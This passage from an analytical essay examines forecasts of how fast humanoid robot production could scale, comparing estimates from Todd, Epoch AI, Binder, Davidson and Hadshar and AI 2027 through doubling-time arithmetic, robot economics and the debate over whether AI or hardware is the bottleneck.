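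One footnote does rely on the robot industry's success, assuming that companies such as Tesla will have built large fleets by 2027 and that data from those fleets will help AI design better robots. Another footnote concerns a claim by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that Elon Musk had built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the usual time. The writers took this with a "massive grain of salt" and said they would otherwise have projected much faster growth.

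The number of robots a car factory could make matters more to these forecasts than any press release. In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025), Benjamin Todd calculated that the world's car factories might produce about a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years. By weight, 90 million cars of 1,500 kg each equal 1.7 billion robots of 80 kg, and Todd assumed that half of this capacity would remain after conversion. That is about nine robots per car, while *AI 2027* assumes one.

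Epoch AI's evidence supports the lower figure. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory could make about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, close to the 0.1 cars that a car factory makes. If the world's car factories built one robot in place of each car, they could make 90 million humanoids a year, a tenth of Todd's estimate.

This estimate rests partly on a company target. Agility Robotics says its factory will eventually make 10,000 robots a year, and Denain and Rivière assume it will reach 60% of that. The factory currently makes 150 to 500 a year. Using its current output would multiply the floor space needed for a given number of robots by at least 12. That would be too pessimistic, because the low output may reflect a lack of customers. The similar figure for car factories is better evidence for the estimate than Agility's target is.

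Denain and Rivière put production at about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, doubling every six months, but warn that this rate comes from a tiny and unusual base. They imagine that robots suddenly become useful at the end of 2027. In that scenario, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. They had estimated 10 to 30 million from historical surges in production, but lowered this after considering the time needed to build factories and make precision gears.

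Their starting assumptions have held up so far. They assumed growth would slow to a doubling every nine months and that makers would be producing about 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027. Counterpoint counted 16,000 shipments in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 64,000. If that rate doubled every nine months, it would reach about 230,000 by the end of 2027.

Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses American data on what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. It finds that output could double in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. The paper mentions Tesla's reported aim of selling Optimus for $20,000, but the result doesn't depend on that price. Robots and chips are such a small part of the automated economy that making them ten times as expensive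 would hardly change its growth rate.

The estimates that agree on a doubling time of about a year are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *AI 2027* refers readers to Forethought, where Davidson and Hadshar work, and they cite Todd. Binder's calculation is more detailed, but it uses data from the same American statistical agency as Davidson and Hadshar's main estimate. None of these writers sells robots, which removes one incentive to exaggerate, but they may still benefit from the extra attention that a dramatic scenario attracts.

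Their later work is no more cautious about robots. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for the physical economy eventually doubling every week, as well as limits from natural resources. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario recommending that governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to the scenario, it would otherwise arrive in 2030. A reader there quotes a footnote in which governments negotiate severe limits on robot production, so the group still expects robots to multiply quickly if nobody restrains them.

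### Which errors matter most

If the number of robots grows at a steady rate, the time to reach a milestone is:

years = doubling time in years × log₂(robots needed ÷ robots at the start)

Growing from 20,000 robots to 100 million is a 5,000-fold increase, which takes about 12.3 doublings. If the true starting number is 2,000, it takes about 3.3 more (log₂ 10).

| Doubling time | Years from 20,000 to 100 million | Years from 2,000 to 100 million | Delay from the tenfold error |
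|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| 1 year | 12.3 | 15.6 | 3.3 |
| 2 years | 24.6 | 31.2 | 6.6 |

Mistaking a two-year doubling time for a six-month one makes the forecast more than 18 years too early. A tenfold error in the starting number shifts the forecast by 1.7 to 6.6 years, depending on the doubling time.

Todd's essay started from perhaps 10,000 humanoids a year, but Denain and Rivière's trend implies only about 4,000 in 2024. At one doubling a year, that gap equals 1.3 years of growth. Yet production has since grown much faster than that. The 2026 total is likely to be about 54,000, more than the 40,000 that yearly doublings from 10,000 would have given.

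If trackers overcount shipments by half every year, the growth rate they report is still correct. A tracker overstates growth when the percentage it overcounts by rises, or when it widens its definition. Suppose reported shipments rise from 18,000 to 54,000 in a year, but 10,000 of the second year's robots are wheeled models that the tracker had left out before. The apparent doubling time is 7.6 months, and the real one is 9.3. Over 12.3 doublings, the difference adds up to nearly two years.

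Forecasts in which growth speeds up depend even more on the learning rate. Suppose the number of robots doubles in the first year, and the doubling time halves after a fixed number of doublings. The 12.3 doublings then take about 8 years if the doubling time halves after every five doublings, 5.6 years if it halves after every three (Davidson and Hadshar's figure for the whole economy), and 2 years if it halves after every one (ARK's figure for robots). Using ARK's figure instead of Davidson and Hadshar's would therefore bring the milestone forward by more than three years.

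Robots that wear out quickly could prevent this growth altogether. If owners spend everything their robots earn on new robots, the fleet's yearly growth rate is roughly:

growth rate = 1 ÷ years for a robot to earn its cost − 1 ÷ years it lasts

Dividing 0.69 by this rate gives the doubling time.

| Time to earn its cost | Robots last 10 years | Robots last 3 years | Robots last 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
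| 5 months | 4 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 1 year | 9 months | 12 months | No growth |
| 2 years | 21 months | 4.2 years | The fleet shrinks |

A robot that ran for 1,250 hours a year, like Figure's at BMW, and worked at half human speed would do about $14,000 of work a year at the wage Davidson and Hadshar use. If it cost $100,000, it would take about seven years to earn that back, but Todd assumes a robot lasts three. This doesn't refute Davidson and Hadshar's estimate, which assumes AI that controls robots as well as the best human workers control their bodies, but it shows how much the estimate depends on that assumption.

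The discount on useful work also implies a delay. In the middle case of the earlier calculation, the 18,000 humanoids shipped in 2025 worked as many useful hours as 390 people, or one person for every 46 robots. A forecaster who had counted each robot as one worker would be 5.5 doublings too far ahead. That is about three years if the doubling time is six months and 11 years if it is two years, though better software could make the delay far shorter.

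### What robots on stage can tell a forecaster

Shipment counts include humanoids bought for shows and laboratories. To forecast how much work robots will do, we need to know what an hour of useful work costs, how many tasks the robots can do, how often they fail and how fast factories can expand.

Todd calculates that a $10,000 robot working around the clock for three years costs $0.40 an hour, before maintenance and electricity. At 1,250 useful hours a year, the same robot would cost $2.67 an hour, seven times as much. Either would be cheap compared with an American worker. But at $100,000, which Todd gives as today's price, a robot working 1,250 useful hours a year would cost $27 an hour and would struggle to compete even if it worked at human speed. We could learn the price from a dance troupe's order for 500 robots, but not the number of useful hours.

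*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) gives a better picture of range and reliability by assessing robots one task at a time. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robotic arm, already handles fragile and rigid goods in a real warehouse at close to human speed. No robot has yet connected all the cables inside a PC, and in the closest attempt at assembling IKEA furniture, a person drove the screws. Physical Intelligence, a robot software company, averaged about 52% reliability on a set of difficult household tasks that included using a key.

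They identify transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places, as the main bottleneck. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but working 20 hours a day can make up some of the difference. In Figure's hour-long package-sorting video, the robot was more than 95% accurate and about four times slower than an average worker. Figure did not show it handling other types of package.

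Counting humanoid shipments can also understate progress in automating physical work. Denain and Rivière report that makers produced about 570,000 robotic arms and 16 million drones in 2025, and they judge that a humanoid is rarely the best robot for an industrial job. Binder likewise expects an automated economy to rely on arms, cranes and self-driving excavators. If humanoids disappoint while warehouse arms improve, companies could still automate much of the economy's physical work.

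Display robots are most useful for forecasting manufacturing capacity. A robot that dances needs many of the same gears as one that carries boxes, so each order gives suppliers practice and a reason to expand. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world's current output of precision gears could support at most about 500,000 humanoids a year. If the annual number doubled every six months from 54,000 in 2026, makers would reach that limit after 3.2 doublings, or in less than two years, unless suppliers expanded. Denain and Rivière expect suppliers to expand.

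### Whether advanced AI would remove the bottlenecks

Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoids are not more useful. Cotra thinks the robots' "brains" are probably a bigger problem than their bodies, so smarter AI could make many existing robots valuable at once. Lee points to hands, batteries and repairs, which better software cannot fix on its own.

Binder offers historical evidence for Cotra's view. People began using remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material in the late 1940s, and later used them to build structures underwater and perform surgery. If a person can do skilled work through a machine, the machine's body must be good enough for that work. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job, including engineering and animation, would also have the skills to operate such machines.

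The methods behind language models seem to be helping robots. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison based on 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. A model trained broadly and then adapted to each task matched or outperformed specialist models on nearly all tasks. Physical Intelligence's software can also fold laundry and tidy up in homes where it has not trained. In *Import AI 463*, Clark (2026) describes ENPIRE, Nvidia software that lets AI agents run their own experiments on physical robots. This could reduce the need for human robotics researchers, though the robots still have to carry out every trial.

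Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that robotics is harder to automate than AI research because computers can test a new AI model inside a data centre, while testing a robot requires costly feedback from the real world. According to the essay, AI could design better simulations, which would help, but robots would probably still run into hard physical limits, especially in their hands.

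Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) also names high-quality training data as a limit on progress, and lists cost, complexity, energy efficiency and safety as obstacles to humanoids. Fortune (2026) reports that there is no equivalent of the internet for data on robots' physical interactions. In the same article, Deepak Pathak, a founder of Skild AI, argues that robots already at work will generate the missing data, so the company that deploys first will win. That argument helps Skild raise money, and it holds only if customers accept robots that are not yet fully trained.

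China's data-collection centres could help to settle whether AI or hardware is holding humanoid robots back. If operators can do a job quickly and reliably through a robot, better AI should be able to do it with the same hardware. If they keep dropping things, the hands or sensors probably need work, but failures would be weaker evidence than successes because a clumsy control system could make a good robot perform badly. The centres could publish success rates and speeds for each task, which would be far more useful to forecasters than the number of robots they have bought.

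Some tests would take a long time even with excellent AI. To show that a joint lasts 10,000 hours under normal use, an engineer has to run it for nearly 14 months. Running a thousand joints at once doesn't shorten the test, although heavier loads or good simulations might. Safety evidence does accumulate faster with a larger fleet. If robots run for 3 million hours without a serious injury, a regulator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one per million hours. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would reach that total in 150 days. The robots shipped in 2025 would together need more than four years, at the middle estimate of 709,000 useful hours a year for all of them.

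Lee's experience of reporting on delivery robots also makes him cautious. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's robots delivering lunches at a university and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though Lee knows of no major hardware breakthrough they needed. He suspects the causes are a mixture of repair costs, human support and thin profit margins. Todd expects regulators to demand better-than-human safety in some jobs. *AI 2027* avoids much of this delay by assuming that governments will waive red tape in special economic zones, a political assumption that can't be checked by testing robots.

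How much AI shortens the wait for a good humanoid depends heavily on whether it can speed up the physical steps too. Suppose, as a rough example, that a good humanoid is ten years away, with four years of design and programming and six of building, testing and approval. AI that did the design and programming ten times faster would cut the wait to 6.4 years, and even if that work took no time, the other six years would remain.

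Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to shorten the physical steps as well, at first by directing human workers. They guess that this could double each worker's output, triple firms' efficiency and double the number of manual workers, for a roughly tenfold increase. They base the tripling on the gap between top and average firms, part of which is due to better equipment. Todd guesses that superintelligence could make robot production expand two to ten times as fast as in historical examples.

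Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, commenting on the forum version of Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?*, guessed that makers would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. Starting from 54,000 a year, production would have to double every 26 days. The fastest wartime case in Denain and Rivière's main list is American synthetic rubber, whose output grew 4.65-fold a year, doubling every five and a half months. Another commenter thought that scaling up would take 20 years, and doubted that car factories were the right comparison because a robot has many precise joints that need careful calibration.

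Today's commercial record can't show which of these views is right, because it includes no attempt by a superintelligence to build a factory. According to Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Lee describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and those who, like him, do not. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls for more thought about the physical steps between automated AI research and technologies such as nanotech. Estimates of how long each step would take would at least show where the two sides disagree.

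Lee and Cotra agree on some of the evidence to watch. Cotra wants to see graphs of humanoid production and of how quickly robot hands are improving. Lee would expect faster progress if he saw humanoids becoming cheaper, easier to repair and much more numerous, even if their hands were poor. Inflated production counts could mislead both of them. Shipments have roughly tripled in 2026, but a rise in robots for shops and theme parks should change Lee's forecast less than a rise in robots that work for months without repair.

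### Why cognitive AI is a separate question

The fact that most humanoids are on stage or in laboratories doesn't mean that AI in general is overhyped. Binder notes that by August 2026, AI systems were producing original proofs of long-standing open problems in mathematics, and researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Robots had contributed almost nothing to either development. Davidson and Hadshar expect cognitive work to be automated before physical work because it produces far more data and isn't slowed by physical constraints.

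Weak robots could still slow cognitive AI indirectly. AI companies need chips and power plants, and better robots would help build them if workers eventually run short. Davidson and Hadshar expect expanding robot factories to supply AI with much more energy and computing power, but only after AI research has sped up. A crash in humanoid shares might also make investors more cautious about AI. The direct loss of business would be small, since physical AI, including cars, brings in only about 2% of Nvidia's revenue at the latest quarterly rate.

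A robot failure caused by a worn gear is no evidence about AI research, but one caused by software that cannot learn a new task from a few examples is some evidence of a weakness that other AI systems may share. In the second case, a forecaster should check whether AI also struggles to learn new tasks on a computer before changing the predicted date of an Automated Coder.
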